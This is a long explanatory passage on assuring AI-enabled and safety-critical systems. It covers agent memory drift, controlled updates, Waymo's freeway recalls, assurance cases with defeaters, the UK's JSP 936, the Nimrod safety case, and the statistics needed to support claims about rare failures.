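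Richard and colleagues describe a naval version of this problem. An agent maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The picture mixes the agent's inferences with its observations, so the new officer may mistake an old guess for a sighting. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the test evidence current, but it would remove the continuity the officers wanted.

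A better check is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when approved, and sometimes give it the same inputs as the live agent. Testers must first measure how much the frozen copy's decisions vary when the inputs are the same. Suppose it handles 500 referrals twice and makes different bookings for 20 of them. If the live agent then differs from it on 50 of the 500, chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison shows only that the live agent has changed, so staff still have to find out whether it has learned something useful or something false.

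To find the cause, testers can change one part of the memory at a time and keep everything else the same. Deleting the false note may not be enough to correct the memory, because the agent may have copied the note into a summary or passed it to another agent, and may keep acting on those copies.

### Updates and pre-approved changes

Updates are easier to manage than memory because somebody knows when they happen. Testers should check that the new version does what the update was meant to do and still does what the old version did. Suppose the old X-ray tool finds 880 of 1,000 stored urgent cases and the new one finds 900. The new version may have found 50 cases that the old one missed, and missed 30 that the old one found. If most of those 30 patients have metal implants, the update has made the tool worse for the orthopaedic ward, even though it finds more urgent cases overall.

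Testers also need to add recent cases and failures from service to the stored set, so that it reflects changes in how the system is used. They should keep some cases hidden from the supplier, as in an operational test.

A full retest may take longer than users can safely wait for a fix. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there is often too little time to retrain a deployed model completely when it needs correcting. As a compromise, a regulator can approve certain changes in advance. Richard and colleagues cite the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which authorise a limited range of changes to a medical device.

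Such a plan might let the X-ray tool's supplier retrain it on images from new machines. In testing, the new version would have to find at least as many urgent cases as before on every type of machine, without exceeding a fixed rate of false alarms. Adding a new disease would fall outside the plan. But if the test images include no patients with implants, the supplier could make several permitted updates in a row that each make the tool worse for those patients.

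### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, after years of service on city streets. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director had already said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The company therefore knew about the general hazard before launch, but it learned from service how its cars would fail.

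In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo reported that its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

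The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. The recall was a software update, which began on 16 June, and the company started returning to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company expanded its California service area in August.

The update did not solve the problem. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from such closures. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes another incident, on 6 November, in which a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

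On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. It kept serving city streets and testing on freeways outside California with specialists at the wheel. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and the other for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported on 20 November that Waymo was still working on the fix for closed lanes.

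Fielding in steps limited the damage. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and it could suspend freeway driving without stopping its whole service. But some of those construction zones had workers and equipment in them, so the absence of injuries may be partly due to luck.

The 13 entries before the June recall happened on only three dates. Several cars running the same software can make the same mistake before their operators react. To prevent this, the operators need to learn of the first entry within minutes and direct the other cars away.

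Restricting the operating domain also works only if the car or its operators can tell where the limit is, and a closure can appear on a road that was open an hour earlier. Waymo had a similar problem with flooded roads. NHTSA recorded that the company had tightened its weather limits by 20 April as an interim remedy. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

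A fix also needs its own evidence. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars for a software update because some had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's warning lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but this overall record does not show whether a particular fix works.

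### People who did not choose the risk

The workers in those closed lanes had not agreed to take part in a test. Critics of gradual fielding object that it exposes people to a system before anyone has shown it is safe, and that many of those people cannot refuse. Even passengers who choose to ride may not understand the risk. In May, a Waymo drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit, and CBS News quotes a passenger as saying he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

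Supporters reply that every new system must have its first real users at some point, and that waiting can also lead to deaths. The hospital's current queue delays some patients with collapsed lungs. But this reply holds only if the new system is probably better than the old process, and the evidence for that must be gathered before fielding. Gradual fielding therefore adds to earlier testing but cannot replace it.

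The reply also holds only if operators can stop the system in time. The hospital can switch its tool off after a few long waits, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing it for anyone to download. A limited release does not protect people if a single failure could be catastrophic.

The decision to stop a system also should not rest only with the company that earns money from it. Waymo restricted its own freeway service twice in the spring, but resumed it with a fix that proved inadequate. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, welcomes the firmer action in November. California will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

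### What the operating records leave out

To calculate a failure rate from the eleven times Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, someone also has to count the closures that the cars handled correctly. The rate would be one in 100 if the cars met 1,100 closures in that period, but one in 10,000 if they met 110,000.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against treating records kept for regulators as if they were designed to compare systems. California has required companies that test driverless cars to report disengagements, in which automated driving stops and a person may take over. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city, even if its cars are worse. NHTSA's crash reports have a similar weakness because they omit the distance driven and several reports may describe one crash.

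Lin and colleagues want developers to plan before fielding how they will collect exposure data, because they may be unable to recover it afterwards. Developers should start with the claim they will want to make, then decide which outcomes, opportunities for failure and conditions they need to record. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane may not log that it met one, so Waymo would need to compare its cars' routes with the road authorities' lists of closures.

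The X-ray tool could have the same blind spot. While radiologists read every image, the hospital can find the cases that the tool missed. If the hospital later let the tool clear normal-looking X-rays without a radiologist, it would no longer see those misses. To find them, it would have to keep sending a random sample of the cleared images to radiologists, and pay for that reading even in months when they found nothing.

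The organisation with the best records usually also has an interest in what they show. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and under what conditions, while outsiders mostly see incidents. Lin and colleagues would still let operators take part in evaluation, because outsiders often cannot do it without operators' data. They want operators to disclose how they define and count events, and to give independent researchers controlled access to their data to repeat the analysis.

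## The case for an explicit argument built from many kinds of evidence

Outsiders who obtain an operator's records still need to know what the operator concludes from them and why. Supporters of assurance cases want that reasoning written down as an argument that others can check and that combines several different kinds of evidence.

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) sets out this view for ordinary software. Its committee placed the burden of proof on developers and asked them for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. No system is dependable in every respect, so a claim has to name the property it covers, the level of dependability and the environment it assumes. A railway signal, for example, might need separate reliability figures for two kinds of error. Wrongly showing "stop" only delays trains, so the railway might tolerate it once in 10,000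 hours, but it might tolerate a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours.

The committee called testing indispensable but rarely sufficient for a system that has to be highly dependable. It took much the same view of trial releases, which it thought could provide some evidence when a system needs only modest dependability. Developers have to fill the gap with analysis, which often depends on an assumption about the world outside the software.

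The committee's example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy wind in 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both the left and right landing gear were under compression, because its designers had assumed that an aircraft without weight on both sets of wheels must be in the air. The aircraft slid on a film of water for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing a pilot. The software had met its specification. The committee thinks that writing out the argument might have exposed the designers' assumption. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but a reviewer can at least question an assumption that is written down.

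### A small case for the X-ray tool

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template arguments for Dstl, define a claim as an assertion about a property of a system. Evidence consists of facts, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. A claim such as "the tool is safe" is too vague for any fact to support directly, so whoever is making the argument divides it into sub-claims specific enough for evidence to settle. When the claim is about safety, people usually call the result a safety case.

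The hospital group might claim that, among adults X-rayed in the coming year, no more than 1 X-ray in 10,000 will show an urgent finding and still wait twelve hours for a radiologist. With 200,000 X-rays, that allows up to 20 such cases.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 480 of the year's 4,000 urgent cases | Detection rates on a random sample of the group's own X-rays, and three months of silent running |
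| At most 1 in 80 of the missed cases waits twelve hours | A simulation of the queue, checked in a live trial, and records of how often ward staff phone the radiologist |
| When the software stops, at most 10 more urgent cases a year wait that long | Night drills in which engineers switch the software off, and a review of the rule that puts the queue back in order of arrival |

The argument adds the 6 long waits from missed cases to the 10 from stoppages, for a total of 16. This assumes that long waits have no other cause, but an outside reader might name one. For instance, radiologists may leave even flagged X-rays unopened on a very busy night. The hospital would then need a fourth sub-claim, with its own evidence.

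A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, as 30 long waits in last year's trial would. Others only weaken the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, ward staff may phone less often once the tool is running because they assume it has already moved the X-ray up. The phone records predate the tool, so they cannot show whether this happens. If staff phoned for only a quarter of the patients, the missed cases would add 18 long waits, bringing the total to 28 and making the claim false.

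The hospital could answer this defeater by counting calls during a limited release. It could also add a rule that moves any X-ray to the front after eight hours unread. The National Research Council's committee recommended this kind of design, in which each critical property depends on one or a few small components that people can check thoroughly and that keep working when the rest of the system fails. Engineers can test a timer far more completely than a neural network. If the timer works and enough radiologists are on duty, the claim hardly depends on how many cases the network misses.

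This may be the committee's most useful idea for AI, since nobody can analyse a large neural network line by line. But it works only where a simple rule can prevent the harm; a timer, for example, can't stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

### Evidence about the product and the process

Product evidence concerns what the finished system does, such as its detection rate. Process evidence concerns how people built it, including who labelled the images and how developers corrected faults. Many safety standards require developers to follow stricter procedures for more critical software, on the assumption that software built this way fails less often. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly cite an earlier conference paper that questioned this assumption.

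Some certification schemes implied that following the strictest procedures gives confidence that software will fail less than once in a billion hours. A National Research Council committee wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis". A sample of a factory's output is good evidence about the rest because the parts are identical, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice, and even an excellent organisation can produce a badly flawed program. Extending such certification procedures to AI is harder still. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers a table of AI safety measures for each level of criticality and concludes that developers could hardly ever show these measures to be as effective as the ones for ordinary software.

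Process evidence can still reveal problems that tests of the product would miss. Suppose the supplier bought its training images from a broker, and some came from the hospital group's own archive. The group's random sample would then include images that the network had already learned from, and the measured detection rate would be too high. The test results would not reveal this, but a record of data provenance, meaning where each image came from and who labelled or changed it, would. Provenance records can also show who could have planted a hidden trigger, and version records show whether the software the hospital switches on is the software it tested.

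A supplier's record is weaker evidence, because the quality of one product is a poor guide to the quality of the next. Even a long record with the same product can mislead. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, its assumptions about flight no longer held and the rocket was lost. Two hundred hospitals' satisfaction with the X-ray tool is good evidence only if their patients and machines resemble the group's.

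Test results can also be process evidence. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, whom the committee quotes, thought the real value of tests was in exposing weaknesses in developers' methods and skills. If the hospital finds that the tool misreads every image from one make of machine, a patch will fix that fault, but the hospital should also ask why the supplier's own tests missed it, since they may have missed other faults.

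Good process evidence can let a failure-free test support a stronger forecast. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, consider an expert who is 95 per cent confident, before testing, that a system has no critical faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, the expert can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. This could apply to the timer but not to the network, which is known to miss about one urgent case in eight.

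### What the UK's JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns many of these ideas into rules for UK defence. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones.

Software engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that meets it. The MOD accepts that this is often not possible with machine learning, because the behaviour comes from training. Teams must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together achieve the intent of the requirement. They must also carry out a hazard analysis and describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data.

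Teams must keep three sets of data separate: one to train the system, one for developers to judge when it has learned enough, and one for a separate team to verify the result. They must also record the provenance of all data from collection onward. The MOD wants data to be balanced, which can mean over-representing rare situations so that the system learns to recognise them. An evaluator would have to reweight a success rate measured on such data before using it as a forecast.

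Verification must cover the whole operating domain, including its edges, and teams must show that the system behaves safely when an input falls outside it. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones.

The MOD recommends but does not require that teams support their claims that they have tested enough with evidence, such as how much of the operating domain the tests covered. A team could therefore obey every compulsory rule on verification without explaining why its tests were sufficient, which is what supporters of explicit arguments care about most. The gap is smaller for systems that could injure people, because teams must include the risks from AI in the wider safety case.

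AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standard as AI built for the MOD. If a supplier uses third-party software, it must argue convincingly that this does not undermine confidence in the product. Where a supplier's evidence falls short, MOD teams may have to produce more themselves. That can be difficult, since the National Research Council found that developers can rarely build a strong case after finishing the system. If the remaining uncertainty is too great, the MOD must not adopt the AI. Teams may, however, argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or machine it replaces.

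Version 1.1 of JSP 936, dated November 2024, still seems to be current. The MOD promised to review it at least every two years, so a revision may be close. The MOD described it as an "aiming point", and some teams are still far from meeting it. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 review by Cockburn and Farrow, who identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including how to tell whether evidence and arguments are adequate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the duty to monitor performance has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms.

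### The US framework and cases for frontier models

JSP 936 mostly lists evidence to produce, whereas *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim that the evidence must support. It proposes that the top-level claim for every AI-enabled system in US defence should be that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk for as long as it exists. A team plans how to support this claim, builds the case, and maintains it while the system is in use. The system counts as assured only when the people concerned have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case.

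Kapusta and colleagues want to combine the evidence in one argument because specialists now work separately. Security testers may look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither group may notice that an enemy could use a doctored image to make the robot move dangerously. With a single argument, somebody would have to supply evidence that this cannot happen or admit that there is none. The team also hopes that clearer requirements will speed up fielding, but this is unproven because it has yet to provide templates and worked examples.

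Researchers and developers have begun to make similar arguments about frontier language models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four that a developer could use: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe; safeguards would prevent it from doing so, which is what OpenAI had to argue for GPT-6 Astra; the model's behaviour can be trusted even though it could do harm; and trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe. In October 2025, Anthropic published a case that its deployed models posed a very low risk of sabotage, along with an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR.

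These cases depend much more on reasoning than the hospital's does, because no developer has a record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The hospital can count long waits and correct its estimate within months.

### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose the hospital's experts read the case and are 95 per cent confident in its claim that at most 1 X-ray in 10,000 will lead to a long wait for an urgent patient. If the claim is wrong, they think the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Since 2 X-rays in 100 show an urgent finding, that would mean half of all urgent patients waiting twelve hours. The overall rate is then at most

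(1 − doubt) × claimed rate + doubt × rate if the claim is wrong

which is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 6 in 10,000. The hospital should plan for up to 119 such patients a year, although the claim allows only 20. Of those 119, 100 come from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong.

| Change to the case | Long waits a year, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Engineers show a rate ten times lower, and the doubt stays at 5 per cent | 102 |
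| Reviewers cut the doubt from 5 to 1 per cent, and the claimed rate stays the same | 40 |

Supporting the argument better cuts the total by two-thirds, while a much better tool barely changes it. So the hospital would gain more from checking whether ward staff still phone than from making the network more accurate.

The limit of 1 in 100 needs its own evidence. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), who worked out this arithmetic in *Confidence*, assumed no such limit. In their worst case, a system that does not meet its claim fails every time, so 5 per cent doubt about the claim gives an overall failure rate of about 5 in 100, however strict the claim. This assumption is too pessimistic for an X-ray queue, where staff would notice if half of the urgent patients were waiting all day, but more reasonable for a system that has to work once, in an emergency, with no earlier sign of trouble.

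Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 safety experts to judge a safety-critical system. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but the average failure rate implied by their answers was about 1 in 100, because they allowed a small chance that the rate was much worse.

Assessors already allow for this informally by arguing for a stricter claim than they need. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, doubts about how developers had written the protection software led assessors to weaken their reliability claim tenfold. Assessors can be more confident in a weaker claim, but nobody has shown that ten is the right factor for software, let alone for AI.

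### When two lines of evidence share an assumption

Adding a second, independent line of evidence can reduce doubt about a claim, but Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, show why it is usually too optimistic to multiply the doubts left by each line. If each line alone leaves a 12 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, multiplying gives 1.4 per cent for the two together.

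One study modelled a system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence was 4,602 tests without a failure and a formal verification that the software matched its specification. The tests are worthless if the testers' method of recognising a wrong answer is faulty, and the verification is worthless if the specification is wrong. People who misunderstand what the system must do may make both mistakes, so the two flaws tend to occur together.

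In one example, each line alone left 12 per cent doubt and the two together left 4.5 per cent, three times what multiplying the two doubts would give. In another, adding the verification to the tests reduced the doubt only from 7.4 to 6.2 per cent. The gain shrank as the two doubts became more closely linked.

When the link was very strong, a successful verification even lowered confidence slightly. In the model, software always passes verification against a wrong specification, whereas imperfect software often fails verification against a correct one. A pass is therefore some evidence that the specification is wrong, in which case the testers were probably also misjudging the results. Littlewood and Wright do not say how often this would happen with real experts and systems. All their figures come from an idealised model, so they can show that shared assumptions matter but not how much they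 matter in practice.

In the X-ray case, the sample of stored images and the three months of silent running share an assumption of this kind, because both treat the radiologist's report as the truth. If radiologists and the tool miss the same faint collapsed lungs, both sources will overstate the detection rate and still agree with each other. CT scans of some of the same patients would be a better second source, because they show collapsed lungs that may not be visible on an X-ray. A third set of X-rays with radiologists' reports would add much less, even if it were far larger.

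### Cases written to persuade

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson objected that the people who write an assurance case usually want the system to enter service. People whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports this conclusion and give less attention to evidence against it. A long, well-organised document can hide this confirmation bias. Leveson wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

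The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, which the British Ministry of Defence accepted in 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case should have identified the danger of fuel reaching hot pipes, but the people who prepared it had misjudged that danger. They assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. About 40 per cent of the hazards were still open when the contractor presented its results.

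The hospital could make the same mistake. If its managers have already signed the contract, the person writing the case will know which answer they want.

### Defeaters and independent challenge

Supporters of assurance cases accept much of this criticism and have tried to make doubt part of the method. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues want authors to write defeaters into the case, next to the claims they could undermine, and either answer them or show how much doubt remains. They held two workshops where people from the MOD and Dstl, with experts from the US and Germany, looked for defeaters in the template arguments. They also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. At the hospital, a second team could try to show that more than 20 urgent patients will wait twelve hours. It would probably look first at January, when queues are long and radiologists are off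 sick.

In Assurance 2.0, the version of the method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, reviewers check whether a case's logic is sound, estimate how probable its claim is, examine the challenges and the answers to them, and list the risks that remain. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no new information anyone can reasonably foresee would overturn the conclusion. A simple device such as a timer might meet that standard, but it is a high one for a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow.

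This largely answers Leveson's objection, provided that the challengers are serious. Authors can fill a case with easily answered defeaters, and a list of defeaters contains only the doubts that somebody thought of. Formal independence also doesn't guarantee scrutiny. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had supported the contractor's work without reading the reports. A challenger needs time to read the case and the standing to reject it.

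There is little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. The National Research Council noted that critical software projects had used the component practices successfully for more than a decade, but it did not compare those projects with similar ones that had not used them. It also found that existing certification schemes had a mixed record and that some were counterproductive. That is a reason to try something else, but it does not prove that assurance cases work. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The same reforms introduced a new regulator and new safety equipment, so it is hard to tell what the cases contributed.

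Researchers could directly test whether an explicit argument helps by planting faults in some AI-enabled systems, leaving others sound, and asking two groups of reviewers which to field. One group would get the usual test reports, and the other would get the same evidence arranged as a case with its defeaters. If the second group did not reject more of the faulty systems than the first, or if it rejected as many sound systems as faulty ones, the extra work would be hard to justify.

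## How much testing a claim about rare failures needs

An assurance case for a dangerous system nearly always claims that some serious failure is very rare, and the five views first disagree over how to support that claim. People who favour representative sampling would run many trials and count the failures. Others reply that the worst failures are too rare to run enough trials before fielding, so the evidence has to come from analysis, a deliberate search for failures, or experience in service. Part of this dispute rests on arithmetic that all sides accept.

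### What a clean run of trials supports

Suppose a software fault sometimes loses an X-ray, so that no radiologist ever sees it. Let p be the chance of losing each X-ray, and assume that the losses are independent, meaning that one loss makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n X-rays in a row all get through is (1 − p)^n. If testers see no losses, they can ask how large p could be before such a clean run would be too lucky to believe. By convention they draw the line at a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

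p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the tool could still be losing 1 X-ray in 1,000, which is 200 a year across the hospital group.

| Claimed limit on losses | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them from all the group's X-rays | Losses a year that the claim still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 or 6 days | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 weeks | 20 |
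| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 18 months | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 15 years | 1 every five years |

Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a tool with a loss rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit. To calculate the chance that the rate is below the limit, testers also need a prior, which is how likely they thought each value of p was before the test.

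A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, it gives the chance that the next m will also be clean as

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is about one half. So after 3,000 clean X-rays, there is only an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and a 1.5 per cent chance that a whole year's 200,000 will be. A tester who wants to be 95 per cent sure can predict a clean run of fewer than 160 more X-rays.

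The uniform prior is pessimistic because it assigns a 50% probability to the tool losing more than half of all X-rays. An expert who is already fairly sure that a system has no critical faults can use the same test to predict a much longer run without failures. That prediction then depends mostly on whether the expert had good reason to be sure.

### Two papers on very high reliability

In 1993, two papers applied this reasoning to aircraft software, for which a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure.

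Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that an observer with no prior belief about a system's reliability must see it run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failure to give it an even chance of running a billion more. They then asked whether other evidence could reduce the testing needed. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much running time raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule that out was another long failure-free run.

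A development method's good track record gives less assurance about its next system than people expect. If the method has produced ten very reliable systems out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining a good record with a long test without failures would raise confidence, but not dramatically. They concluded that nobody could yet validate such high reliability in complex software.

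Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing such a system until its first failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running together.

Butler and Finelli also examined a common workaround, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose two fail together once in 10 million hours, because the teams found the same part of the job difficult. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would still believe an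 estimate that was more than 300 times too low. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli pointed out that such experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones.

Neither paper rules out testing for more modest claims, and the international safety standard IEC 61508 takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

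### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same bound to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about

3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

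without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

Safe cars could easily fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over that distance, so it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times safer will still fail about a quarter of the time. If deaths occur, the distance required grows. If a fleet's true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that it is safer.

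Testing claims about more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system's rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release and would also need other methods.

### What Waymo's record adds

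By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (roughly 180 instead of 1,020), and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58).

Waymo's service reached this scale because passengers paid for the driving. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 test cars, while Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars by June and did not need a test driver in each. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

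Kalra and Paddock's argument was about what developers can show before release, so this record does not refute it. Waymo clears each software release using other evidence, including a safety case, and treats the crash record as a check afterwards. The record also does not yet settle the question about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo says it has driven too little for a statistical comparison, and it does not report fatal crashes separately.

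The 82 per cent figure also depends on how Waymo calculated the human rate. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raised the human rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo matched the comparison to the parts of each city where its cars drive, but could not match the time of day. It compared its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the result does not show how the cars compare with a careful, sober driver. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a separate one. It is therefore little help in judging Waymo's driverless freeway service, which began in November 2025 and which California barred from its freeways in November 2026.

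An outside study supports the general finding, though it used a different measure and found a smaller effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this was 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the four areas studied, although Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin.

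Waymo's total also pools every software version it has used without a driver. The average is a fair summary of the service's record so far, but using it to forecast the next version, which has driven no miles, requires an argument that the new version is at least as good as the old ones.

### Starting from what is already known

Conservative Bayesian inference includes such arguments in the calculation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, begin with an assessor who can defend only one statement. For example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

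If nobody dies in n miles, the least favourable prior puts all of the 90 per cent on exactly a hundredth of the human rate. It puts the other 10 per cent on a rate only just worse than the human one, since a clean run does least to rule that out. The confidence after testing is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the target rate (here a hundredth of the human one) and p is the rate the assessor wants to claim. Starting from 90 per cent, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the car matches human drivers after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Starting from 10 per cent, it takes 476 million.

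The reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could justify a strong prior if the car has a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Like the timer in the hospital's safety case, such a backup supports a strong prior only for the failures it can prevent.

A single death also sharply increases the mileage the method requires. For the stricter claim of about four deaths per billion miles, again starting from 90 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles with no deaths but 3.9 billion with one. This is because, under the least favourable prior, good cars now have almost no chance of killing anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the cars being tested are not good ones.

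Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much further driving is needed when the software changes. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. At 99 per cent certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million, which is more than the original claim required.

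*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses these methods to plan staged fielding. It describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers predict safe operation only for a limited period ahead and extend their predictions as the system operates for longer without failure.

### Testing hard cases more often

Another way to need fewer trials is to run more of them where failures are likely, then correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It is closely related to the reweighting that converted the supplier's detection rate into the hospital's.

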